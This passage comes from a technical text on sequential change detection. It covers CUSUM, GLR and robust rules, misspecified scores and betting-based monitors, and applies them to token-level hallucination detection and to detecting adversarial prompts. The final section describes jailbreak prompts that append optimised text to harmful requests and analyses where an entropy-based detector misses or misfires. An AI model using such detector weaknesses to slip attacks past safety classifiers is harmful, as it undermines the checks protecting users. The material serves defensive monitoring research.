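When the mean of normal data moves from 0 to 1, whether the Shewhart rule or CUSUM is better depends on how long the change lasts. If both have a mean time to false alarm of about 938 observations, the Shewhart rule has a 5.7% chance of detecting a change that lasts three observations, while CUSUM starting from zero has between a 2% and 3% chance. If the change lasts ten observations, the Shewhart rule's chance rises to about 18%, and CUSUM's rises to at least 50%.

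Between these extremes, the best rule needs memory of only part of the past. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov studied such short-lived changes in *Sequential detection of transient changes*. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) uses a family of rules with finite memory to maximise the probability of detection within a window of fixed length. In general, the stopping threshold for these rules depends on the recent data. When the window is a single observation, it becomes a constant threshold on the current likelihood ratio, which is Shewhart's rule.

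## When the distributions are unknown or the data are dependent

The optimality results so far require $f_0$ and $f_1$ to be known and the observations to be independent. An operator can estimate $f_0$ from the outputs of a healthy model, but rarely knows $f_1$, because the change hasn't happened yet. Neighbouring outputs may also depend on each other. In most of these cases Lorden's formula still holds with a suitable information number, and some rule reaches it as $\gamma$ grows. At realistic values of $\gamma$, though, the delay can be much longer, or false alarms much more frequent, than the formula implies.

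### An unknown post-change distribution

Suppose the healthy flag rate is 2%, as in the running example, but the rate after the change could be anything from 4% up. Let $I(p)$ be the information number for a change to rate $p$. A rule designed without knowing $p$ can't do better than the best rule designed for $p$, so for every $p$ its Lorden delay is at least $\log\gamma/I(p)$ to first order. In his 1971 paper, Lorden found a single rule that reaches all of these bounds.

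This generalised likelihood-ratio (GLR) rule extends CUSUM's maximisation. CUSUM chooses the change point that makes the evidence strongest, and the GLR rule chooses the post-change rate in the same way:

$$G_n = \max_{0\le k\le n}\;\sup_{p\ge p_1}\;\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} Z_i(p).$$

Here $Z_i(p)$ is the log-likelihood ratio of output $i$ for a change to rate $p$, and $p_1$ is the smallest rate worth detecting. In the hand-run example, CUSUM's sum was 5.42 nats at output 55, after four flags in 16 outputs. A rate of 25% fits those outputs best and gives a sum of 6.89 nats.

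Choosing the rate after seeing the data also inflates the evidence from a healthy model, so the GLR rule needs a higher threshold $h$. Lorden bounded the increase for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes normal data and flags. For a test that starts at a given output and looks only for increases,

$$P_\infty(\text{the evidence ever reaches } h) \;\le\; e^{-h}\left(1+\frac{h}{I(p_1)}\right).$$

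To prove this, we first bound the probability that the evidence at the best-fitting rate reaches $h$ after exactly $n$ outputs. This happens only if there are enough flags. At the rate that best fits the smallest sufficient number of flags, any larger number also gives at least $h$ nats, so the probability is at most $e^{-h}$. We need this argument only for the first $h/I(p_1)$ outputs. After that, whenever the evidence at the best-fitting rate reaches $h$, the evidence at $p_1$ does too, and the probability that the evidence at a single fixed rate ever reaches $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. Adding the probabilities gives the bound.

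By Lorden's theorem on parallel tests, the mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$ if this probability is at most $1/\gamma$. For $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and $p_1 = 4\%$, the bound requires a threshold of about 16.9 nats, compared with 9.2 for a known rate. At a 10% flag rate, it would take about 91 outputs to accumulate the extra 7.7 nats. As $\gamma$ grows, the extra threshold becomes negligible relative to $\log\gamma$, so the rule is first-order optimal for every $p$. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe the inequality as usually too pessimistic. They give a closer approximation, proportional to $\sqrt{h}\,e^{-h}$, but it doesn't guarantee the required mean time to false alarm.

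The GLR rule also takes more computation. CUSUM can discard old candidates for the change point because each new output adds the same $Z$ to every candidate's sum. With the GLR rule, each candidate has its own best-fitting rate, so a candidate that scores lower now can still score highest later. A window-limited version considers only recent change points. According to Xie and colleagues, it remains asymptotically optimal in certain cases if the window length is chosen to suit $\gamma$. The window must be long enough to detect the smallest change of interest. For a rise to 4% at $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the first-order formula gives about 1,160 outputs.

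Another option is to average the likelihood ratios over many possible rates, which Xie and colleagues call the mixture approach. In the betting argument, each gambler divides his coin among several rates before he sees any outputs. The bets are still fair, so a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is still safe. If he divides the coin equally among ten rates, he always has at least a tenth of what he would have had by betting it all on the best one. When the true rate is one of the ten, an alarm therefore needs at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats more evidence than if the rate were known, or about 27 more outputs for a change to 10%.

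Lorden and Pollak later proposed adaptive rules that estimate the post-change parameter from earlier observations and apply that estimate to the next one. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that these rules are easier to compute than the GLR rule.

### An unknown baseline

A wrong $f_0$ changes the false alarm rate. If the operator estimates the healthy flag rate at 2% but it is really 3%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5.3 has a mean time to false alarm of about 1,350 outputs instead of 6,660. This error is easy to make, because about one in nine samples of 500 outputs from a model with a 3% flag rate will have 2% or less of the outputs flagged.

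In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) reversed the usual problem. He fixed the post-change distribution and the acceptable delay, and looked for a rule with the longest possible mean time to false alarm at every baseline in a given range. Lorden's bound then gives an upper limit on the mean time to false alarm instead of a lower limit on the delay. If $I_\theta$ is the information number of the change from baseline $\theta$, a rule with a Lorden delay of $t$ has a mean time to false alarm of at most about $e^{tI_\theta}$, to first order in the exponent.

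The obvious approach is to maximise the likelihood over the baselines too, and compare the resulting ratio with a single threshold. Mei showed that for exponential families this is the same as CUSUM designed for the baseline nearest to the post-change distribution. That baseline is the hardest to rule out, so when the evidence against it reaches the threshold, the evidence against every other baseline already has. This rule gives the best guarantee that holds for all the baselines, but it raises false alarms more often than necessary at baselines further from the post-change distribution.

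Mei's own rule requires more evidence against baselines that are easier to rule out. It raises an alarm when, for some starting point $k$,

$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\log\frac{f_1(X_i)}{f_\theta(X_i)} \;\ge\; t\,I_\theta \qquad\text{for every baseline }\theta \text{ in the range.}$$

For exponential families, this rule has a mean time to false alarm of at least $e^{tI_\theta}$ at every baseline, and its delay is at most about $t + C\sqrt{t}$, where $C$ is a constant, so it reaches the bound at all the baselines. Only the two ends of the range matter. The evidence against each end takes about $t$ observations on average to reach its required level, but the rule raises an alarm only when both have reached it, and random variation makes one take longer, which adds the $\sqrt t$ term.

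Mei tested the rule on normal data with an unknown mean between $-1$ and $-0.5$ before the change and a mean of 0 after it. He tuned every rule to a delay of about 20 observations. The table gives the simulated mean times to false alarm.

| True mean before the change | Best possible | Mei's rule | CUSUM designed for $-0.5$ | CUSUM designed for $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ | 233 | 206 | 233 | 125 |
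| $-0.7$ | 1,384 | 1,324 | 1,227 | 938 |
| $-1$ | 118,223 | 83,619 | 31,641 | 118,223 |

The CUSUM designed for a baseline mean of $-1$ has a mean time to false alarm of 118,223 observations if that baseline is correct, but only 125 if the true mean is $-0.5$. An operator who relied on the first figure would get nearly a thousand times as many false alarms as expected. Most of this difference is unavoidable, because even the best rule has a mean time to false alarm of only 233 observations when the true mean is $-0.5$.

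If the baseline and post-change distributions are both unknown, no single rule can in general reach the bound for every pair. Mei instead uses a rule that reaches it for at least one post-change distribution at each baseline, and for at least one baseline with each post-change distribution.

### Distributions known only to lie in a set

Sometimes an operator knows only that the healthy flag rate is at most 2% and that a change worth detecting raises it to 10% or more. In *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009), Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn consider rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$ for every possible $f_0$, and look for the one with the shortest worst-case delay over all distributions that fit such bounds.

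Their solution is an ordinary CUSUM designed for the least favourable pair, the pre-change distribution $\bar f_0$ and post-change distribution $\underline f_1$ that together make detection hardest. The log-likelihood ratio between these two must tend to be higher under $\bar f_0$ than under any other possible pre-change distribution, and lower under $\underline f_1$ than under any other possible post-change distribution. CUSUM then has both its most frequent false alarms and its longest delay at this pair. By Moustakides's theorem, no rule does better at this pair, so none has a better worst case over all the possible distributions. The proof also requires some regularity conditions, including that any observation possible under the other pre-change distributions is also possible under $\bar f_0$.

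In the flag example, the least favourable pair is 2% and 10%, so the CUSUM used there is also the robust rule when the healthy rate is at most 2% and the changed rate is at least 10%.

The price is a longer delay when the true distributions are easier to tell apart. Compared with a CUSUM designed for the true $f_0$ and $f_1$, the robust rule's delay is longer by a factor that, for large $\gamma$, is at most

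$$\frac{D(f_1\|f_0)}{D(f_1\|\bar f_0)-D(f_1\|\underline f_1)}.$$

The denominator is the average amount each changed output adds to the robust sum. If the flag rate rises from 2% to 20%, that average is 0.254 nats and the information number is 0.298, so the delay is at most 17% longer. If the healthy rate was 1%, the delay could be up to 69% longer.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues also compared the robust rule with the GLR rule in simulations. The data were normal, with a mean of 0 before the change and an unknown mean between 0.1 and 3 after it. They set $\gamma$ to 1,000. The table gives the Lorden delay of a CUSUM that knows the new mean, and the delays of the robust and GLR rules as multiples of that delay.

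| Mean after the change | Delay of CUSUM with known mean (observations) | Robust CUSUM, relative delay | GLR rule, relative delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 242.7 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 0.2 | 111.5 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| 0.4 | 43.2 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| 0.6 | 23.5 | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 2.05 | 1.18 |

For the smallest change, the GLR rule takes twice as long as the best possible rule, even though the GLR rule is first-order optimal for every mean in the range. For a mean of 1, the robust rule takes twice as long as the best possible rule. The factor above would allow up to 5.3 times as long, but it assumes a threshold close to $\log\gamma = 6.9$ nats. A CUSUM designed for a change of 0.1 needs a threshold of only about 2 nats at this $\gamma$.

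The sets can also allow for occasional bad data. Unnikrishnan and colleagues consider normal observations in which a small fraction may come from any distribution. Peter Huber had already worked out the least favourable pair for hypothesis tests. The CUSUM based on this pair caps the log-likelihood ratio at both ends, so no single observation can contribute much. In one of their cases, with a mean shift of 1 and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the CUSUM that allows for 5% bad data has a delay of 15.1 observations, compared with 9.1 for the CUSUM designed for the true distributions. When the allowance is 0.5%, the delays are 11.3 and 10.4.

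### The wrong score

Many monitors add up a score, such as a quality rating or a classifier's output, that isn't a log-likelihood ratio for any distributions the operator has in mind. Let $Y$ be the amount an observation adds to the sum, and suppose it is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. A CUSUM built on $Y$ will then detect the change, but we still need to know how quickly.

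Find the positive number $\omega$ for which

$$E_0[e^{\omega Y}] = 1,$$

where $E_0$ here means the average of a single observation under $f_0$, and $E_1$ will mean the average under $f_1$. Now define $g(x) = f_0(x)\,e^{\omega Y(x)}$. This function is never negative, and its total is 1 by the choice of $\omega$, so $g$ is a probability distribution. Also, $\omega Y = \log(g/f_0)$. A CUSUM on $Y$ with threshold $a$ is therefore the ordinary CUSUM for a change from $f_0$ to $g$, with threshold $\omega a$.

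By the betting argument, its mean time to false alarm is at least $e^{\omega a}$, so the threshold must be about $\log\gamma/\omega$. After the true change, each observation adds $E_1[Y]$ on average. To first order, then,

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma}{J}, \qquad J = \omega\,E_1[Y].$$

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calls $J$ the realised information rate. It can't exceed $I$, because

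$$I - J = E_1\left[\log\frac{f_1}{f_0} - \log\frac{g}{f_0}\right] = E_1\left[\log\frac{f_1}{g}\right] = D(f_1\|g) \ge 0.$$

Itkin proves the same inequality with the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which expresses the divergence as a maximum over all possible scores. The identity above also shows that a wrong score is the right one for some other post-change distribution, and that the loss from using it is the divergence between the true post-change distribution and that other one.

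For example, a monitor might add 1 for each flag and subtract a fixed allowance $k$ for every output, so a flagged output adds $1-k$ and a clean one subtracts $k$. The table shows the result for four allowances when the flag rate rises from 2% to 10%.

| Allowance $k$ | $\omega$ | Realised rate $J$ (nats per output) | Change that the score suits | Extra delay for large $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
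| 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.055 | 2% to 4.3% | 54% |
| 0.0503 | 1.69 | 0.084 | 2% to 10% | none |
| 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.080 | 2% to 13% | 6% |
| 0.08 | 2.48 | 0.050 | 2% to 20% | 70% |

The usual rule of half the shift gives an allowance of 0.06, halfway between the two flag rates, and loses little information. Itkin states that $J$ equals $I$ whenever the score is a multiple of the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant, but the constant also has to be right. Any score for flags has this form, since it takes only two values, yet the table shows losses of up to 41% of the information.

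A better allowance can't fix every score. Suppose the checker grades outputs as clean, minor fault or serious fault, with shares of 90%, 8% and 2% before the change and 82%, 8% and 10% after it. Here $I$ is 0.085 nats. If the monitor gives one point for a minor fault and two for a serious one, its realised rate is at most 0.063 nats, so even with the best allowance the delay is about a third longer than necessary. This is because minor faults are equally common before and after the change, so they aren't evidence of it, but they still earn a point. Multiplying all the points by a constant doesn't help, because $\omega$ is divided by the same constant.

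### Learning the score from examples

If the operator has examples of both healthy and changed outputs, a classifier can learn the log-likelihood ratio without a formula for either distribution. Train it on equal numbers of each to give the probability $q(x)$ that output $x$ came from the changed model, and use cross-entropy as the training loss. This loss is $-\log q$ for a changed example and $-\log(1-q)$ for a healthy one. For a given $x$, the average loss is proportional to

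$$-f_1(x)\log q - f_0(x)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = f_1/(f_0+f_1)$. The log-odds are then

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = Z.$$

Itkin credits this result for CUSUM to Gong and co-authors, who studied versions of the rule in which a neural network supplies the score.

The result holds for a perfectly trained classifier. A real one learns from a limited sample, so its rate is lower than $I$ by the divergence derived above. Its features may also omit some of the evidence in the outputs, which more training on the same features cannot recover.

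The log-odds also depend on the mix of training examples. If only one example in ten comes from the changed model, the log-odds are too low by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ nats. In the running example, a flag would subtract 0.59 from the sum instead of adding 1.61, so the sum would stay at zero. Itkin corrects for this by subtracting the midpoint between the average log-odds of the two kinds of example. This correction is exact for normal data with equal variances, and for flags it is equivalent to the allowance of 0.06.

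If a classifier is overconfident and its log-odds are always twice the true value, $J$ is still equal to $I$, but $\omega$ is one half. A threshold of $\log 10{,}000$ then guarantees a mean time to false alarm of only 100 outputs. The operator can avoid this by using healthy outputs to set the threshold. This requires no examples of the change, because $\omega$ depends only on $f_0$.

### Dependent observations

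When observations depend on each other, the evidence in a new one is what it adds to the evidence already seen. Each log-likelihood ratio therefore uses conditional probabilities:

$$Z_i = \log\frac{f_1(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})}{f_0(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})}.$$

CUSUM adds these up and resets at zero as before. Each bet is fair given the past, so the betting argument still holds, and a threshold of $\log\gamma$ still keeps the mean time to a false alarm at or above $\gamma$.

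Lai's theorem of 1998 gives the delay. It replaces the law of large numbers for independent data with an assumption that the average evidence per observation after the change settles at some constant $I$. For the lower bound, the evidence must not run far ahead of this average. In the form that Bartroff and Tartakovsky give for independent data, the condition is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

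$$\sup_{\nu\ge 0}\;P_\nu\left(\max_{1\le n\le M}\;\frac1M\sum_{i=\nu+1}^{\nu+n} Z_i \;\ge\; (1+\varepsilon)\,I\right)\to 0 \qquad (M\to\infty).$$

This is the step in the block argument that limits how much evidence the changed model can produce within a block. Under this condition and some regularity conditions, every rule has a delay of at least $\log\gamma/I$ to first order, by both Lorden's and Pollak's measures. For CUSUM to reach the bound, the evidence must also not accumulate much more slowly than $I$ per observation. Xie and colleagues state this as a requirement that the probability of the average evidence over $n$ observations differing from $I$ by more than $\varepsilon$ must shrink fast enough that its sum over all $n$ is finite.

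Positive correlation usually makes a lasting shift in the mean harder to detect. Take normal data with standard deviation 1, and suppose that the best prediction of each deviation from the mean is half the previous one. If the mean moves from 0 to 1, half of this shift is already predictable from the previous observation. The unpredictable part of each new observation shifts by only 0.5, and its variance is 0.75, so

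$$I = \frac{0.5^2}{2\times 0.75} \approx 0.167 \text{ nats},$$

compared with 0.5 for independent data. The first-order delay triples.

If the operator ignores the correlation and uses the score for independent data, $x - \tfrac12$, the sum of the scores over a long run is three times the correct evidence, apart from small terms at the ends. The realised rate is therefore still 0.167 nats, but $\omega$ is one third. Each extra nat of threshold makes false alarms about 1.4 times rarer, instead of 2.7 times. For a shift in the mean, ignoring correlation therefore harms the false-alarm rate much more than the score.

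These rates apply to long runs. Itkin warns that the long-run correction can greatly overstate the delay if an alarm usually comes before the correlation between scores has died out.

### Monitoring by betting

The betting argument can also be used to design a monitor. So far the gamblers' bets have been likelihood ratios, but the false-alarm guarantee holds for any bets with no expected profit while the model is healthy. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), builds on this idea for text and images, where there is no realistic way to write down $f_1$.

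Before output $t$ arrives, the bettor chooses a witness function $w_t$, which should take higher values after the change than before it, and a stake $\lambda_t$. Both may depend on all earlier outputs. The output then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$1+\lambda_t r_t, \qquad r_t = w_t(X_t) - E_\infty\big[w_t(X_t)\,\big|\,X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}\big].$$

The average return on a healthy model is zero, however the bettor chose $w_t$, and the stake must be small enough that wealth stays positive. As in the earlier argument, a new bettor with one coin joins before each output. Adding up everyone's wealth gives a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts rule:

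$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

Taking the largest single fortune instead gives a version of CUSUM.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced the general theory of such monitors. They call a non-negative process $M$ an e-detector if

$$E_\infty[M_T] \le E_\infty[T]$$

for every stopping time $T$. In betting terms, the average total wealth never exceeds the average number of coins paid in. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches $\gamma$, then $M_T \ge \gamma$ at the alarm, and so

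$$E_\infty[T] \ge E_\infty[M_T] \ge \gamma.$$

This guarantee holds at every finite $\gamma$ and doesn't depend on $f_1$.

The betting method can also cover many pre-change distributions. Suppose the witness function is 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean output, and the monitor subtracts 0.02 from it to get the return. The bets then lose money on average whenever the pre-change flag rate is below 2%, so the guarantee holds for all of those rates. The outputs can depend on each other, as long as the chance of a flag given the past outputs never exceeds 2%.

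With these bets, a stake of $\lambda = 4.08$ multiplies wealth by 5 after a flag and by 0.918 after a clean output, which are the likelihood ratios for a 10% rate. A stake of 1 multiplies it by 1.98 and 0.98, which suits a change to about 4%. If the rate actually changes to 10%, wealth grows by 0.050 nats per output with a stake of 1, instead of 0.084 with a stake of 4.08, and the first-order delay is 68% longer. The growth rate of any fixed bet is a realised information rate, so by the same proof it can't exceed $I$.

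The guarantee adds some delay, because the threshold has to be safe for every set of bets. In the running example, the safe threshold of $\log\gamma$ made CUSUM's delay about 70% longer than the false-alarm target required. The Shiryaev-Roberts version, which adds up the fortunes, avoids most of this extra delay. With threshold $\gamma$, its mean time to false alarm is about $1.7\gamma$, and exceeding the target in this way adds only six or seven outputs to the delay.

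A bettor who has to discover the change from the data also loses time, because the bets earn little until the witness function separates changed outputs from healthy ones. Fixing the witness function in advance avoids this delay, but it works well only if the operator has guessed the kind of change correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

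All of this requires knowing the healthy average of the witness function. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set of $m$ healthy outputs, which the bettor may not use to choose the bets. The false-alarm guarantee then holds only in the limit as $m$ grows, although they report that sets as small as 30 worked well in their tests.

Thirty outputs are far too few to estimate the rate of a rare event. A healthy model with a 2% flag rate produces no flags in 30 outputs about 55% of the time. The monitor would then estimate the healthy rate as zero, so the bettors would lose nothing on clean outputs and gain on every flag. With a stake of 1, each flag would double the total, and about seven flags would take it to 10,000. A healthy model produces that many in roughly 350 outputs.

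## Detecting a change inside a single generated text

In the examples so far, each observation was a complete output. A monitor can also watch a single text, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as an observation. Most conditions of the optimality theorems then fail. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, nobody knows their distributions, the text may be only a hundred tokens long, and the change may end after a few tokens.

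### The start of a hallucination

Itkin's June 2026 preprint, which introduced the term "realised information rate", treats the start of a hallucination as a change point. A hallucination here is a passage that the model's source documents contradict or don't support. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers in which human annotators marked such passages. The test set has 2,700 answers and about 341,000 tokens. Hallucinations occur in 943 of the answers and make up 4.2% of the tokens.

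In the training data, 0.44% of faithful tokens have a hallucinated token right after them. Once a hallucination begins, it continues to the next token 90.7% of the time, so the average hallucination lasts about 11 tokens.

For each token, the monitor receives 33 numbers, or features, which *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes. Twenty are text statistics, such as whether the word appears in the source and how many recent words do not appear there. Seven come from a model that judges whether the source supports each sentence, and six come from a small language model that measures how surprising each word is. None of the features requires access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

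Itkin compared five detectors. Two score each token separately, one with a linear formula and the other with decision trees, and raise an alarm when any score is high enough. The third is a CUSUM that assumes the features are normally distributed. The last two use a recurrent network, which processes the text from left to right and retains information about earlier tokens. One raises an alarm when the network's estimated probability of a hallucination exceeds a threshold, and the other, the learned CUSUM, accumulates the log-odds of that probability.

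Itkin joined the hallucination-free answers into one long stream and adjusted each detector's threshold until all had the same mean time to false alarm. The table gives each detector's average delay, in tokens, for the onsets it caught, with the share caught in brackets.

| Detector | $\gamma = 50$ | $\gamma = 100$ | $\gamma = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 30.7 (0.35) | 30.8 (0.31) | 35.9 (0.20) |
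| Decision trees | 14.4 (0.38) | 17.9 (0.40) | 21.4 (0.33) |
| Recurrent network, direct threshold | 11.2 (0.26) | 13.4 (0.30) | 14.0 (0.27) |
| Learned CUSUM | 9.0 (0.19) | 11.5 (0.24) | 13.3 (0.32) |

The CUSUM based on normal distributions took about 41 tokens. All these averages exclude missed onsets. When Itkin counted all the tokens remaining in the answer as the delay for each miss, the average delay at $\gamma = 100$ rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

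The false-alarm budget of $\gamma = 100$, which Itkin describes as tight and blames for the low catch rates, still allows an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, and the average answer has 126 tokens. If false alarms came independently at this rate, about 72% of faithful answers of that length would set one off, though false alarms that came in clusters would affect fewer answers. Itkin also counts an onset as missed if the alarm comes before it, so frequent false alarms lower the catch rate. This probably explains why the learned CUSUM caught more onsets as its threshold rose, from 19% at $\gamma = 50$ to 32% at $\gamma = 200$.

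A monitor that raised an alarm at each token with probability 1%, regardless of the text, would also have $\gamma = 100$. In an answer of average length with a hallucination starting halfway through, it would catch the onset 25% of the time, with an average delay of 28 tokens. Real answers vary in length, so the comparison is rough, but the linear detector does little better than this random monitor. The learned CUSUM catches about as many onsets as the random monitor, but much sooner.

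### What made the learned CUSUM faster

At $\gamma = 100$, the learned CUSUM detected the change 19.3 tokens sooner than the linear detector. Itkin split this difference into three steps by changing one component at a time.

| Change to the detector | Delay before and after (tokens) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the linear score with decision trees | 30.8 → 17.9 | 12.9 (8.8 to 17.0) |
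| Accumulate the score with CUSUM | 17.9 → 13.4 | 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1) |
| Replace the trees with the recurrent network | 13.4 → 11.5 | 1.9 (−1.0 to 4.7) |

Two-thirds of the gain therefore came from a better score for each token, and less than a quarter from CUSUM. The recurrent network's contribution could be due to chance. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens on average and the network saved only 0.9, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

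The learned score is still far from the log-likelihood ratio. Itkin estimates that the features carry 3.5 nats per token, of which the score captures 0.78 nats. The first-order delay at that rate is $\log 100/0.78 = 5.9$ tokens, about half the observed delay. The minimum delay at a finite $\gamma$ can be smaller than 5.9, which Itkin treats as a lower bound. If the increments are independent and normally distributed, Siegmund's formulas give about 4.4 tokens, so the rate leaves more than Itkin's factor of two unexplained.

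Dependence between tokens is the likely cause. The scores of neighbouring faithful tokens have a correlation of 0.94, which takes about 22 tokens to disappear. The long-run correction for this dependence predicts a delay of 126 tokens, far longer than the actual delay, so neither formula works at this scale.

Itkin tried several ways to raise the realised rate. Rescaling the score has no effect, and the best monotone reshaping raised the rate only to 0.87 nats. Itkin also had the model answer each question five more times and measured how far the new answers contradicted each sentence. This added an estimated 0.83 nats to the features but didn't shorten the delay.

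Hallucinated tokens differ from faithful ones more in the spread of their features than in the averages. The shift in the averages alone provides only 0.40 nats of evidence. A CUSUM that accumulated evidence from both the averages and the spread detected 6.5 percentage points more hallucination onsets than the best per-token score, but only in text from open-weight models.

### The floor of 1.3 tokens

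Itkin compares all these delays with a "floor" of $\log 100/3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens and describes it as a hard limit on how fast any detector can react. The learned CUSUM's delay is about nine times this floor. The floor comes from Lorden's formula, but several of the formula's conditions fail here.

The formula holds in the limit of large $\gamma$, and $\gamma = 100$ is small. For independent normal observations and a mean shift with a KL divergence of 3.5 nats, the smallest possible Lorden delay at this $\gamma$ is about 1.5 observations. Lorden counts an alarm on the first changed observation as a delay of 1. Itkin appears to count it as 0, since it measures delay as the alarm's position minus the onset's and lists a delay of about zero for a detector given the annotators' labels. On that scale, the minimum in the normal example would be about half a token. These corrections are large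 relative to the formula's 1.3 but small relative to the observed 11.5.

The estimate of 3.5 nats assumes that each feature is normally distributed and independent of the others. Several features are closely related, such as averages of the same quantity over the last 5, 10 and 20 tokens, so the estimate may count some evidence more than once. Itkin checked the estimate with a method that makes neither assumption and got 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Itkin advises treating the floor as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

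Both estimates still treat successive tokens as independent draws from one post-change distribution. Itkin acknowledges that this makes the floor too optimistic, because correlated tokens provide less new evidence. The problem is worst just after the onset, the period that matters for a floor of one or two tokens. When the first hallucinated token arrives, an average over 20 tokens still includes 19 faithful ones, so it can't yet have the distribution it has deep inside a long hallucination.

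Other signals behave in the opposite way. Itkin cites Snel and Oh's finding on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is higher at the first hallucinated token than at a faithful one about 80% of the time, but it distinguishes later hallucinated tokens in the same passage little better than chance. The evidence per token therefore varies with the time since the onset, so a single $I$ can't describe it.

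Some features also seem to require text that hasn't been generated yet. A token's relative position depends on the length of the finished answer, and a whole sentence can't be judged until it ends. If Itkin computed these features from finished answers, the alarm isn't a stopping time, and a live monitor would have longer delays than those reported.

A more basic problem is that Lorden's delay assumes the change lasts until the alarm. If hallucinations end at the rate Itkin estimates, only about a third of them last 12 tokens or more, so an alarm 11 tokens after the onset usually comes after the hallucination has ended. Itkin's other paper gives a median length of 5 tokens. For changes this short, the chance of an alarm before the change ends is a better measure than the mean delay, as in the theory of transient changes.

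Lorden's bound also does not apply to an average delay that leaves out the changes a detector misses. A detector that raised an alarm only when it was certain at the first hallucinated token would have an average delay of zero on Itkin's scale, however few onsets it caught.

The 1.3 tokens are therefore a rough estimate of how fast evidence would accumulate in an idealised stream, and the ninefold gap doesn't measure how much detectors could improve. The comparison between detectors still stands because it doesn't depend on the floor, though Itkin cautions that the data come from one corpus and that the analysis covers only the first onset in each answer.

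Itkin's is the only study discussed here that set its thresholds for a mean time to false alarm, as the theory requires. But the learned score is not the log-likelihood ratio and the tokens are dependent, so Moustakides's theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned CUSUM is the fastest detector at $\gamma = 100$.

### Entropy in adversarial prompts

A monitor can also look for a change within a user's prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) studies prompts in which an attacker appends machine-optimised text to a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it. The change point is the first token of the added text.

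As the model reads the prompt, it produces a probability distribution for each next token, and the detector records the entropy of that distribution. The baseline is the set of entropies from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every user message. The detector subtracts the baseline's median from each entropy and divides by a robust measure of the baseline's spread. It then runs a CUSUM on the standardised values, subtracting an allowance $k$ at each token. The main experiments set $k = 0$.

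Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open-weight models, using 1,012 adversarial and 1,012 ordinary prompts for each. Many earlier detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. To make the test harder, the researchers chose ordinary prompts whose perplexity fell in about the same range as that of the attacks designed to read fluently, so average perplexity could hardly distinguish the two groups.

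The main competing method scored each prompt by the highest average surprise in any window of it, using the best window length for each model. The study compares the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of adversarial prompts caught. Averaged over the six models, CUSUM scored 0.81 and the window method 0.77, though they tied on one model. In a separate comparison on one model, CUSUM scored 0.82 and a trained detector called SPD scored 0.78.

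On LLaMA-2-7B, CUSUM on entropy scored 0.82, compared with 0.70 for an alarm on the highest single entropy. Accumulating evidence helped much more here than in Itkin's experiments, probably because the added text continues to the end of the prompt, which gives the evidence time to build up. Every alarm the CUSUM detector raised on an adversarial prompt came inside the added text.

The detector's advantage may not extend to new attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one family of attacks out of the tuning and then tested on it, CUSUM with $k = 0$ did no better than the window method, and its F1 score was slightly lower.

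False positives are frequent. In tests on LLaMA-2-7B, the CUSUM detector flagged 18% to 29% of ordinary prompts across three samples, while catching 83% or 84% of adversarial ones. The window method flagged 37% to 99% of the ordinary prompts. Even at CUSUM's lowest false positive rate of 18%, about five out of six alarms would be false if 4% of prompts were adversarial, as in the study's simulated deployment.

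Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore suggest using the detector to decide which prompts a slower safety classifier should check. With LLaMA Guard as the classifier, this avoided 42% of calls to it for one version and 34% for another, without lowering F1. They selected these settings on the same prompts they used to measure the savings.

The researchers chose the alarm threshold to maximise F1 on part of the data and tested it on the rest, without aiming for a particular mean time to false alarm. They call the method a heuristic and say that CUSUM's optimality doesn't apply to it, because entropy isn't a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens are strongly dependent.

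Setting $k = 0$ departs even further from the theory. CUSUM needs a score with a negative average before the change, but the standardised entropy should average about zero on an ordinary prompt. No positive $\omega$ then satisfies the equation for the realised information rate, so the rate is zero. Without a downward drift, the mean time to false alarm grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially.

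The study also tried $k = -0.5$, which raised the average F1 to 0.85. With this setting, the sum tends to rise by about half a unit per token on ordinary text, so longer prompts score higher whatever they contain. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra length of the adversarial prompts. The setting can be useful for classifying finished prompts, but a monitor that used it on an endless stream would soon raise a false alarm.

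### Which signal to accumulate

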